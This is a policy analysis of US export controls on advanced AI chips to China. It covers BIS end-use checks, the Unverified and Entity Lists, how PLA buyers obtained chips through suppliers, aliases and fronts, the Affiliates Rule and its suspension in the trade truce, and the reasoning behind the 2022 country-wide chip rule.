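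The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how the second kind works. Compliance specialists pick risky shipments from shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. An export control officer posted abroad then visits the buyer. The specialist recommends one of three ratings: favourable if everything is in order, unfavourable if there are signs of a violation, and unverified if the officer could not finish the check. An unfavourable or unverified rating should lead to further action, such as putting the buyer on an internal watch list.

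BIS had only 11 export control officers for this worldwide, many of them covering several countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's official biography *Richard R. Majauskas* lists mainland China and Hong Kong among the bureau's overseas posts, so at most a handful of the 11 can have worked on China. BIS also borrows staff from the Commerce Department's trade-promotion arm. GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in a study of firearms exports that the same employee might promote sales to a distributor and later have to inspect it. In June 2025 the head of BIS asked Congress for enough money for 30 officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The next year's budget request sought 40 more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*.

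With so few people, BIS could check only a tiny share of trade. From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, American companies made about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 642 of them for verification, or roughly one in 14,600. It selected 84 in both 2020 and 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024.

The inspector general found 99 of those 642 checks still open in BIS's case system. For 23 of them, covering goods worth $1.75 million, nobody had visited the buyer. Specialists had left the other 76 open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, specialists had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. BIS managers learned of these problems from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot send reminders about overdue checks. The bureau agreed to supervise the process more closely. The Commerce Department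 Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a separate audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments.

Money could fix many of these staffing and management failures, but it could not so easily show how chips are being used. An officer who visits a data centre can count the processors and compare serial numbers, but cannot see what they have been computing. To find out, the officer would need the owner's records and some reason to trust them.

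### China's commerce ministry and the Unverified List

American officers also need Beijing's cooperation to check buyers. China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits, and for some licence applications the buyer must get a statement from the ministry about who will use the goods, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former US Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry routinely "constrained" checks in her time and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

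Then the visits stopped. In testimony to Congress, Axelrod (2023), then the head of export enforcement at BIS, said that before October 2022 the Chinese government had not allowed a single check in over two years. (The inspector general's figures for that period are not zero, probably because they include Hong Kong and count the checks that BIS selected.)

When a check failed, BIS usually put the buyer on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy and reliability BIS could not confirm. The company might not have been at its stated address, it might have been unable to show the goods, or its government might have refused to schedule the visit. Listing is a fairly mild penalty because companies can still sell to a listed buyer. They can no longer use licence exceptions, must file electronic export information for tangible goods, and must get a signed statement from the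 buyer before shipping goods that need no licence. BIS added 33 Chinese parties at once in February 2022, according to its *Commerce Adds 33 Parties in the People's Republic of China (PRC)* (2022), but the checks did not resume.

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a stricter policy that gave a government 60 days to allow a requested check, after which BIS could put the buyer on the Unverified List. If another 60 days passed without a completed check, BIS could move the buyer to the stricter Entity List. The accompanying rule, *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), allowed this by recognizing that a company could pose a "significant risk" through circumstances outside its control, including its government's refusal to cooperate, so BIS no longer had to suspect the company itself of anything.

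The same rule added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, ShanghaiTech University and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It removed nine that BIS had been able to verify. BIS announced the change together with its country-wide rule on advanced chips, according to a client alert from the law firm Covington. Both measures rest on the premise that officials may restrict a buyer because they cannot verify it, even without evidence of wrongdoing.

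The threat worked quickly. Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese organisations began contacting American officials to ask for checks. BIS completed more than 90 in the first seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023), and more than 130 in the first year. This weakens the claim that screening could not work in China, because BIS had not tried its strongest threat before it restricted the whole country. But 130 checks were very few compared with almost two million exports a year, and inspectors who get into a building still have to find out what happens there.

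China's cooperation with checks also remained uneven. Kurland (2024), another BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that the bureau had added 31 more parties in China to the Unverified List in 2023 because checks had not taken place in time. At a House hearing in February 2026, a later enforcement witness, David Peters, said he had "not yet seen evidence" of China blocking requests for long periods, according to Lokmat Times. By then, however, the United States had stopped adding names to the Entity List as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Legis1 reported in July 2026 that the freeze had lasted eight months. During the freeze, BIS could not easily carry out the threat of Entity List placement that had led China to allow checks again.

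### An illustration with 1,000 buyers

Suppose that 1,000 Chinese organisations want to buy advanced chips and 50 of them serve the military. These numbers, and the error rates that follow, are invented for illustration.

Suppose also that officials screen every buyer, miss 20 per cent of the military ones and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the civilian ones. They refuse 40 of the 50 military buyers, approve the other ten, and refuse 95 of the 950 civilian buyers. Officials judge most buyers correctly, but 95 of their 135 refusals, or 70 per cent, are mistakes because civilian buyers are so much more numerous.

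Officials can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other:

| Screening | Military buyers approved | Civilian buyers refused | Share of refusals that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: misses 40%, wrongly refuses 2% | 20 | 19 | 61% |
| Middle: misses 20%, wrongly refuses 10% | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Strict: misses 10%, wrongly refuses 30% | 5 | 285 | 14% |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 950 | 5% |

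Moving from loose to middle screening stops ten more military buyers at a cost of 76 more civilian refusals. Moving from strict screening to refusing everyone stops only five more, and costs 665. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm five buyers can do. (The zero in the last row counts only open purchases, and assumes that nobody smuggles.)

If fusion is patchy, fewer buyers serve the military, but a larger share of those refused are civilian. Chinese experts estimated that about 2 per cent of private high-tech firms served the military. At close to that rate, 20 of the 1,000 buyers would do so, and the middle standard would miss four of them while refusing 98 civilian buyers.

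Officials would probably recognise nearly all the state arms institutes and the Seven Sons, so most of the buyers they missed would be private firms and ordinary universities. If the institutes and the Seven Sons made up 15 of the 50 military buyers and officials caught them all, the ten misses would come from the other 35, a miss rate of 29 per cent for that group. Some of the ten might be companies with one small PLA contract, whose chips would hardly matter. But a single missed buyer that resells chips or rents out computing time could supply many of the 40 that officials had refused.

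Inspections after the sale would catch few of the ten military buyers. Under the middle standard, officials approve 865 buyers. If each received 20 shipments a year and BIS checked them at its average rate for China and Hong Kong, it would make about one visit a year among all 865. BIS can do better by targeting shipments that look risky, but the ten were approved because they did not look risky.

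## How did military buyers get chips through suppliers and affiliates?

A military buyer that officials have identified can still get chips if another company orders them. The best-known case is the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which American officials always knew was military. It is the PLA university in Changsha that builds some of China's fastest supercomputers.

### The 2015 listing

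In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List, along with the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (BIS, 2015), NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers at those centres, and officials believed the machines supported work on nuclear explosives. The listing required sellers to get a licence before sending any of the four organisations anything subject to American export law. Officials would review these applications case by case, whereas the same notice set a presumption of denial for seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates.

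The Commerce Department had already acted against one supply route in August 2014, when it told Intel to get a licence before shipping Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain supercomputer projects with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied and the department refused.

In his 2022 analysis for CSIS, Gregory Allen judged that the policy ended direct sales to the Chinese military but completely failed to stop indirect ones. Shell companies bought the processors, and NUDT built new world-leading supercomputers with the latest Intel Xeons. The listing may have made these machines more expensive or delayed them, but Allen doesn't estimate how many chips arrived this way or what buying them indirectly cost.

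Four years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) that NUDT had bought items under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not on the list. *Guofang keji* is Chinese for "national defence science and technology", so the alias was little more than the university's Chinese name with its province in front. All four addresses were in the same district of Changsha as the listed one. A Chinese speaker would probably have recognised the customer, but a program comparing orders with the Entity List could easily have missed it. BIS added the alias and the addresses to the list, and changed the review policy to a presumption of denial.

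The case fits the argument's first premise better than its second, because NUDT could rely on companies that American sellers had no obvious reason to refuse. It does little to support the second premise, that officials cannot tell which buyers are military. Officials knew about the university, and they should not have taken four years to list such a transparent alias.

### What the PLA ordered in 2020

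In June 2022 Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu published *Silicon Twist*, a CSET study of how the Chinese military buys AI chips. They started with 66,321 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had made public in 2020. Zafar describes how they narrowed these down in *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*. Of the records, 21,088 were for equipment. A keyword search for processors, GPUs and similar products left 323 contracts, of which 24 explicitly called for AI chips. Eleven of the 24 named a particular product, usually with a quantity.

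The researchers counted 97 individual chips. Some were GPUs, and others were field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits can be reconfigured after purchase, or application-specific chips, which are designed for one kind of task. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi, designed nearly all of them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea made them. The researchers also looked for orders of high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Sugon, Hygon and Huawei's HiSilicon, but found none.

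Seven Chinese companies won the contracts to supply American-designed chips, and none was on the Entity List or the Military End-User List. According to Zafar, the researchers believed that the Tianjin company Sitonholy was an official Nvidia distribution partner, and it also supplied AI products to Chinese universities. Beijing Hengsheng Technology looked more like a front, because dozens of other Beijing technology consultancies used the same email addresses.

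CSET concluded that probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence from the United States or any other country. The suppliers mostly did not have to evade export controls, because they were on no list and American rules often did not apply to chips shipped straight from an Asian factory to China.

BIS put Sitonholy on the Entity List in April 2024, 22 months after the CSET study had named it. During those months, a seller that checked only the official lists would have found nothing against Sitonholy. In its Federal Register (2024) notice, BIS accused Sitonholy and another company, Beijing Anwise, of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. Kevin Kurland, a BIS enforcement official, told a Senate subcommittee that these two and two other newly listed companies had been "involved with providing AI chips" to military programmes, The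 Japan Times (2024) reported.

CSET compared pursuing such suppliers one at a time to "whack-a-mole" and instead advised controls based on chips' technical features, though not an embargo. Suppliers are hard to pursue partly because chips in transit "do not carry an easily observable signature", as the researchers put it in a passage quoted in Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China’s Path to AI Superiority*. The possible sellers also vary widely. The Wire China reported that bidders in a later and larger set of tenders ranged from traditional defence suppliers to firms with a single employee.

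### How much 24 contracts can show

A handful of genuine contracts is enough to show that PLA units could openly order American-designed AI chips through suppliers that were not on any official list. CSET's summary goes a little further, stating that the cases "prove" that the military gains access to the chips through intermediaries. But the records are contract awards, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether the chips arrived, only that the suppliers were capable of delivering them.

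The sample cannot be used to estimate how many chips the PLA has. Its 24 contracts make up about 0.1 per cent of the equipment records, and they list only 97 chips, while training a large AI model takes thousands. The 97 is a minimum, because some contracts gave no quantity and the PLA awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020 that the researchers could not read. The count also leaves out American-designed chips bought by the universities and private companies that sell finished AI systems to the military. Those chips may be used for more military work than the 97 in the sample.

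Seven suppliers are also too few to show that American lists missed nearly all of the PLA's chip suppliers. If officials had listed 35 per cent of those suppliers, a random sample of seven would still include no listed company about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.049). The lists could therefore have covered as many as a third of the suppliers without making CSET's result very surprising. The seven were also not a random sample, and a PLA unit that relied on a listed supplier would have good reason to keep the contract secret.

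CSET found no orders for Chinese AI chips, which suggests that PLA buyers preferred American designs in 2020, when Chinese alternatives were weaker. But classified contracts could have gone to Chinese designers, and units that bought complete servers might not have named the chips inside.

### Subsidiaries, new names and new companies

A listed organisation can also buy through companies it owns. For most of the Entity List's history, BIS applied what it called a "legally distinct" standard. Restrictions on a listed company also covered its branches in the same country, even under another name, because they were legally part of the same organisation. A subsidiary with its own legal identity counted as a separate buyer, so unless BIS listed it by name, an American seller could treat it much like any other customer.

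Offices abroad also helped military buyers get chips. BIS gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. Under the old standard, the restrictions did not cover the office unless BIS had listed it separately or there was information that the goods were meant for the listed company in China.

A subsidiary that orders chips may have a legitimate use for them. A large Chinese group may have a listed radar institute and an unlisted company that makes power-plant equipment, and the second may want chips for its own factory. But the seller sees the same order whether the subsidiary keeps the chips or passes them to its listed owner. Passing them on is a violation, which neither the seller nor BIS is likely to see.

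BIS tried to address this by listing affiliates individually. In June 2019 it listed Sugon, a supercomputer company that had publicly acknowledged a variety of military customers. The same notice listed Sugon's majority-owned subsidiary Higon and two chip companies in Chengdu. Higon held a majority of one of them and what BIS called a "substantial ownership share" of the other, through a joint venture. Officials had to trace the group's shareholdings, write a separate entry for each company and collect 18 aliases.

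A listed organisation can rename a subsidiary or set up a new one faster than BIS can list it, because BIS has to notice the change, put the case to a committee of several departments and publish a rule. BIS was already worried about this in 2015, when it gave the NUDT group no advance warning, partly because the organisations might have used the time to create aliases or change addresses. By 2025 it was complaining that it "frequently published additional final rules" to name affiliates and that the listed organisations could still create more.

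### Sophgo and Huawei

A front company orders goods for someone else and may share no owners with the real customer. American officials suspect Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, of acting as a front for Huawei. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI processors, but since 2020 American rules have largely kept it from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend processor and found a chip that TSMC had made. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't set to ban Huawei intermediary Sophgo over AI chip supplies*, TSMC confirmed that the chip matched a design Sophgo had ordered, stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the American and Taiwanese authorities. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to halt shipments of certain advanced chips. In a statement quoted by Malay Mail (2025), Sophgo said it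 had never had "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei".

In January 2025, BIS listed 16 companies, made up of Sophgo and firms linked to it. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. The South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) describes the chip's use in Huawei's processor as illegal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says that the companies supplied Chinese public security bodies, helped to develop advanced chips that further China's weapons programmes, and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". It does not say that Sophgo supplied chips to Huawei. The match between the two chips is strong physical evidence, but the public record does not show how the chip reached Huawei or what Sophgo's managers knew.

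The notice also shows how hard it can be for sellers to screen by name. Sophgo's main company had four aliases, and its affiliates in Wuhan and Wuxi each went by both "Suanneng" and "Sophgo". Even BIS seems to have been confused, since it called one Chengdu company Suanfeng in its explanation and Suanze in the list.

Tracing Sophgo's shareholders might not have helped a seller either. Its founder, Micree Zhan, indirectly held more than 20 per cent of the company, according to Data Center Dynamics. He also co-founded and chairs Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines, but neither his stake nor his role at Bitmain shows a link to Huawei or the PLA.

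The Sophgo case is limited evidence about military-civil fusion because Huawei is a company on the Entity List, not a PLA unit. Sophgo placed its order in 2024, when the country-wide limit on advanced chips was already in force, so a front company can also get around a limit on all Chinese buyers if the manufacturer fails to recognise what it is making or for whom. On the day it announced the listings, BIS also issued a rule to make chip factories check their customers more carefully (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2025).

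### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export restrictions beyond the organisations named on its lists. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which BIS called the Affiliates Rule, applied the restrictions on a listed organisation to any foreign company in which listed organisations held at least 50 per cent. It applied to owners on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, and to some people and companies under Treasury sanctions. The rule covered affiliates in countries such as Malaysia and Germany as well as in China.

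BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury, which had long used a 50 per cent test for companies with sanctioned owners. Many exporters already paid for software that applied the Treasury's test, and BIS hoped this would make the change easier.

The method has three features that matter for the arithmetic:

- **Stakes add up.** If one listed organisation owns 35 per cent of a company and another owns 15 per cent, the total is 50 per cent and the company falls under the rule.
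- **The strictest terms win.** If officials would review sales to one owner case by case and presume denial for the other, they presume denial for the company they jointly own, even if the owner with the stricter terms has the smaller stake.
- **The restriction passes down in full.** Once a company falls under the rule, its own shareholdings count as if it were on the list. In BIS's example, the company that the two organisations jointly own holds 50 per cent of another company, which therefore falls under the rule as well. (Multiplying the stakes would give listed organisations only 25 per cent of it.)

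BIS enforces the Affiliates Rule by strict liability. If a listed organisation owns half of a customer, the seller commits a violation even if it checked the customer and did not know, although its lack of knowledge can affect the size of the penalty. Under the military end-use and end-user rule, by contrast, reasonable checks protect a seller. Sellers can also no longer rely on the government's combined screening list, because most affiliates are not on it.

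BIS expected the rule to lead to about 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year. Those figures do not measure how many companies the rule would reach, because many sellers would probably drop an affiliate as a customer rather than apply for a licence that officials were likely to refuse.

### An example with percentages

In this hypothetical example, a server maker and a radar institute are both on the Entity List. Officials review sales to the server maker case by case but presume denial for sales to the institute. The server maker owns 40 per cent of a cloud-computing company, and the institute owns 12 per cent. The cloud company owns 60 per cent of a trading company in Malaysia and 30 per cent of a software firm. The institute owns another 20 per cent of the software firm. Private investors with no links to a listed organisation own the rest of all three companies. A purchasing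 agent in Shenzhen, wholly owned by its founder, sometimes orders equipment for the institute.

| Company | Stakes that count | Total at first | Total after the server maker sells 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Server maker 40%, institute 12% | 52%, under the rule | 49%, outside |
| Malaysian trader | Cloud company 60% | 60%, under the rule | 0%, outside |
| Software firm | Cloud company 30%, institute 20% | 50%, under the rule | 20%, outside |
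| Purchasing agent | None | 0%, outside | 0%, outside |

At first, a seller needs a licence to supply the cloud company, the trader or the software firm, and officials presume denial for all three. The institute's 12 per cent stake is enough for its stricter terms to apply. The rule also covers the software firm because it includes ownership of exactly 50 per cent.

Now the server maker sells three percentage points of the cloud company to a private investor. Listed organisations' combined stake falls from 52 to 49 per cent, so the rule no longer covers the cloud company. The cloud company's own stakes in the trader and the software firm then stop counting, so the rule no longer covers those two either. If another listed organisation had bought the shares, the total would have stayed at 52 per cent and the rule would still cover all three companies.

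BIS partly anticipated this. It warned sellers to check further when a listed organisation holds a large minority stake in a buyer or shares board members with it, because either may be a sign of diversion. The cloud company may still buy chips for itself, but a seller that knows the chips will go to the institute needs a licence whatever the shareholdings. BIS can also list the cloud company by name, and it asked the public whether the ownership threshold should be lower. But the automatic test counts only ownership. A listed organisation with 49 per cent of a company can often choose most of its directors if the other shareholders are small or friendly, yet neither the stake nor the influence over the board triggers the licence requirement by itself.

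Before selling to the cloud company, an American exporter has to identify the company's direct and indirect owners, check which of them are on a list and find out how much each one holds. It needs current figures because the legality of a sale can change from one day to the next. If the exporter learns that the institute is a shareholder but cannot find out how large the stake is, it may not assume that the sale is allowed. It must determine the size of the stake, apply for a licence or find one of the few exceptions that apply. The exporter is liable even if it never discovers that the institute is a shareholder. Opaque Chinese ownership records make these checks harder.

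The rule's main weakness as a remedy for the known cases is that it never covers the purchasing agent, because no listed organisation owns any of it. The rule would have covered Higon and at least one of the Chengdu companies without separate entries. It would not have covered Sophgo, given the ownership that journalists reported, or CSET's seven suppliers, unless listed organisations owned at least half of each. Because the rule counts only ownership by listed organisations, having an unlisted military owner does not bring a company under it.

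### Suspension in the trade truce

The rule was in force for six weeks. On 1 November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the White House announced that it would suspend the rule for a year from 10 November. In exchange, China agreed to suspend the export controls on rare earths it had announced on 9 October, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) counts the suspension among the main American concessions in the truce. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, told clients that the rule would return automatically on 9 November 2026 unless BIS acted.

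Days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The notice gives no security reason, and BIS left the public's comments on the rule for later. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce. China likewise extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months after an eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

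During the suspension the old standard applies again, and a listed organisation's subsidiary can buy as a separate customer unless BIS has named it. Additions to the Entity List were also frozen for much of the truce, so BIS had given up both the automatic restriction of new subsidiaries and the slower process of listing them by name. The rule was in force for six weeks, which was too short to show whether it would have worked. Sellers were still adjusting to it, and a temporary licence exempted some sales to affiliates in allied countries and to joint ventures with companies based there.

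For advanced AI chips, BIS has meanwhile used a simpler test, whether the customer is Chinese. In May 2026 it issued guidance that selling high-end chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad requires a licence, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). A November 2026 rule on data centres that serve foreign customers depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller can apply this test to a company like the cloud business in the example without knowing whether listed organisations own 52 per cent of it or 49 per cent.

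## Why did the United States restrict every Chinese buyer in 2022?

American officials made the change in two steps. In late August 2022, they sent private notices to two chip designers, using their existing power to stop goods from reaching foreign militaries. On 7 October, they published a rule that applied to every seller.

### The August letters

On 26 August the government told Nvidia that it immediately needed a licence to export its A100 chip to China, Hong Kong or Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes the filing in which Nvidia disclosed this to investors. The requirement also covered the A100's successor, the H100, which was not yet on sale, and complete systems built around either chip. A longer passage of the filing, in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license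 requirements*, shows that the requirement also applied to any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips, so officials had already begun to define a class of product as well as naming specific chips.

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, received similar instructions. It told Reuters that it could no longer ship its MI250 chip to China but believed it could still sell the less powerful MI100 (*AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip*, 2022).

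The law firm Lowenstein Sandler traced the notice Nvidia received to section 744.21, the military end-use and end-user rule, and noted that BIS rarely used "is informed" letters. Officials told Nvidia that buyers might use the chips for military purposes or divert them to a military end user.

BIS had previously used such letters to warn an exporter about a particular customer. Now it applied the same reasoning to every customer in China. Nvidia needed a licence to sell an A100 even to a children's hospital in Chengdu that nobody suspected of wrongdoing, because officials were no longer trying to work out which buyers might pass a chip on.

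A Commerce Department spokesperson immediately linked the letters to fusion, saying the government was keeping American technology from China "in the context of its military-civil fusion program" (*New York Times*, quoted in McGregor 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*). But fusion can't have been the whole reason, since the notice to Nvidia cited the same risk for Russia.

Letters were a makeshift tool because each one bound only the company that received it. Thea Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export licensing, took questions on the new policy in October. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule* (Kendler, 2022), one questioner pointed out that companies that build servers with these chips had received no letters. Kendler would not confirm that any letters existed, but said that 21 October, when the chip limits took effect, was the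 last day to ship such computers to Chinese users without a licence. So for eight weeks Nvidia needed a licence to sell an A100 to a Chinese internet company, while a server maker with A100s in stock apparently did not.

The government also eased the letter's restrictions soon after sending it. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes a further filing in which Nvidia reported that it could continue the exports it needed to develop the H100 and still fill orders through its Hong Kong facility. Officials evidently wanted to keep the chips from Chinese customers but were willing to let Nvidia continue some of its own work in China.

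### All buyers, few products

The 7 October rule replaced the letters with a published standard. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, described the rule as long-awaited and as a follow-up to the August notices. BIS issued it without first asking for public comments, citing the urgency of the threat.

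The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added an entry, 3A090, to its Control List to cover the most powerful chips. Anyone sending a chip in this category to China needs a licence, whoever the customer is. A chip belongs in the category only if it passes two tests.

One test measures computing power. The seller multiplies the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip meets the test if the result is at least 4,800. Chips can handle short numbers faster than long ones, so the multiplication puts both on a common scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The seller must use the highest speed the maker advertises, but leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

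The other test is whether the chip can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, counting both directions but not traffic with most kinds of memory.

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, with a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second. It therefore meets both tests, the second exactly. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, with the same computing power but a slower connection, which CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* puts at 400 gigabytes a second.

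| Chip | Computing score | Connection | Licence needed for every Chinese buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| Invented chip with less power | 250 × 16 = 4,000 | 600 GB/s | No |

The October rule took a small group of products out of buyer screening and left the rest under it. BIS put slower chips below the threshold in a new paragraph of 3A991, so the military end-use and end-user rule still applied to them. The A800 was therefore still subject to buyer screening and its weaknesses, and military buyers later ordered it.

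BIS also kept end-use controls for supercomputers. Another part of the rule requires sellers to get a licence for many ordinary chips if they know the chips will go into a very large Chinese supercomputer. BIS expected this control, together with one on parts for such machines, to produce five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 from the new controls on advanced chips and the computers containing them. Few organisations build supercomputers, which explains some of the difference. But it is also much easier for a seller to tell that it is shipping an A100 to a Chinese address than to find out what the customer plans to build.

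### Chips from Taiwan, and the licences BIS would refuse

The October rule brought chips made in Taiwan under American export law through a new foreign direct product rule. This covers a foreign-made chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant that depends on equipment derived from that technology or software. According to Allen's 2022 essay for CSIS, every advanced chip factory relies on American technology, so the rule also covered foreign competitors of Nvidia and AMD.

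In the earlier example of a GPU that a Shenzhen distributor resold to a PLA institute, the seller needed no licence if it shipped the chip directly from Taiwan or had no reason to know about the institute. If the chip were an A100 sold in November 2022, the seller would need a licence in both cases.

The seller's knowledge still matters, but only knowledge of where the chip is going. The foreign direct product rule applies if the seller knows that the chip is bound for China, and a delivery address in Shenzhen is enough to show that. It doesn't have to find out who the distributor's customers are. (A reseller in a third country that quietly sends chips on to China can still defeat the rule.)

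Officials review applications under a presumption of denial. Kendler said they would consider a chip's non-commercial uses and the risk of diversion to the military, which she called particularly important because of military-civil fusion. She also said that American and allied companies' facilities in China would get case-by-case review, but the rule gives that treatment only to items for making semiconductors. So an American company that wanted A100s for its own data centre in Shanghai faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one.

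The few exceptions to the licence requirement cover such things as repairs, software updates and shipments for US government agencies, but none covers a Chinese customer with a clean civilian record.

### Where BIS mentioned fusion

The rule applied to every buyer, but BIS only partly explained why it could no longer tell buyers apart, and it did not do so in its discussion of AI chips.

BIS mentions military-civil fusion once in the opening background of the October rule, as part of China's effort to modernise its forces. The passage on AI chips that follows doesn't mention it. That passage covers BIS's concerns about military planning, weapons design and surveillance, along with more specialised uses such as electronic warfare and jamming. These are good reasons to keep chips from the PLA, but they justify refusing a search engine company only if chips or their benefits pass from civilian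 owners to the military, and BIS hardly argues here that they do.

BIS wanted Chinese chip designers to obtain a licence before sending certain production technology to foreign factories. It cited a "historical precedent" of Chinese-designed chips being diverted to military modernisation, but gave no figures or examples with that claim.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed military-civil fusion most clearly in the part of the rule on "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. US persons already needed a licence to support certain weapons programmes and foreign military-intelligence bodies, but generally only if they knew they were doing so. BIS wrote that fusion "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses" and so weakens such controls. It therefore told US persons that they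 needed a licence to help China's advanced chip factories, even if they could not determine what the chips were for.

This reasoning would also support a country-wide limit on AI chips. If a control depends on what people know, and military-civil fusion keeps them from knowing it, officials can remove the knowledge requirement. But BIS was writing about engineers who service machines in a Chinese factory and can't tell which of its chips will end up in missiles, not about companies that sell GPUs to Chinese universities.

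In the rule, BIS named 28 Chinese organisations of concern, including the National University of Defense Technology, the supercomputer maker Sugon and the chip designer Phytium. All 28 were already on the Entity List, so naming them doesn't show that military buyers were impossible to find. BIS extended the controls on these organisations to more foreign-made goods because, it said, many supercomputer parts based on American technology come from factories outside the United States. BIS could close that gap in its jurisdiction for known military buyers without restricting anyone else.

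The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) was more direct a year later, when it updated the rule and answered 43 public comments on the first version. Replying to a commenter who had praised the benefits of trade with China, BIS said military-civil fusion had made it "much more challenging" for both government and exporters to identify transactions that would be only for civilian use. In the same answer, it called its controls "focused" and contrasted them with controls on an entire country. The controls did cover only certain products, but they applied to every buyer in China.

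Another commenter argued that companies' compliance programmes should reduce the need for new controls. BIS answered that such programmes follow the rules as written and can't replace them. It did not claim that the programmes had missed military buyers, or estimate how many.

The 2023 reply defended a decision already made, so it is weak evidence of what motivated officials in 2022. The spokesperson's September 2022 statement and Kendler's October briefing are better evidence because they show that officials were citing fusion at the time. The spokesperson described fusion as a threat, a channel through which American technology strengthened the PLA, but the public documents contain little about whether officials could have blocked that channel by choosing buyers more carefully.

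### Allen's case for refusing everyone

Allen made the argument that BIS had mostly left out. He wrote that China's leaders designed fusion to make the best commercial AI available to the military at all times. He read the new policy as the Biden administration telling Beijing that if China insisted on fusion, ending all sales of these chips was "the only realistic way" to keep them from military use. That wording is Allen's interpretation of the decision, and BIS did not say anything so definite in the rule.

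Allen's argument depends heavily on the word "realistic". By October 2022 the government had not tried several less drastic measures. It had no foreign direct product rule for PLA buyers as a group, it had few inspectors, and it adopted its most effective threat against blocked inspections only on the day it announced the chip limits. Allen compared a ban with the screening that existed, which was underfunded and full of legal gaps, rather than with the best screening officials could have built.

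A better system would still have had to stop the same buyers from evading it. The PLA had bought chips through small suppliers that were not on any list, and Allen noted that Chinese organisations can switch shell companies within days or weeks. Officials who thought even a few thousand smuggled or diverted chips could matter had reason to doubt that extra inspectors would be enough.

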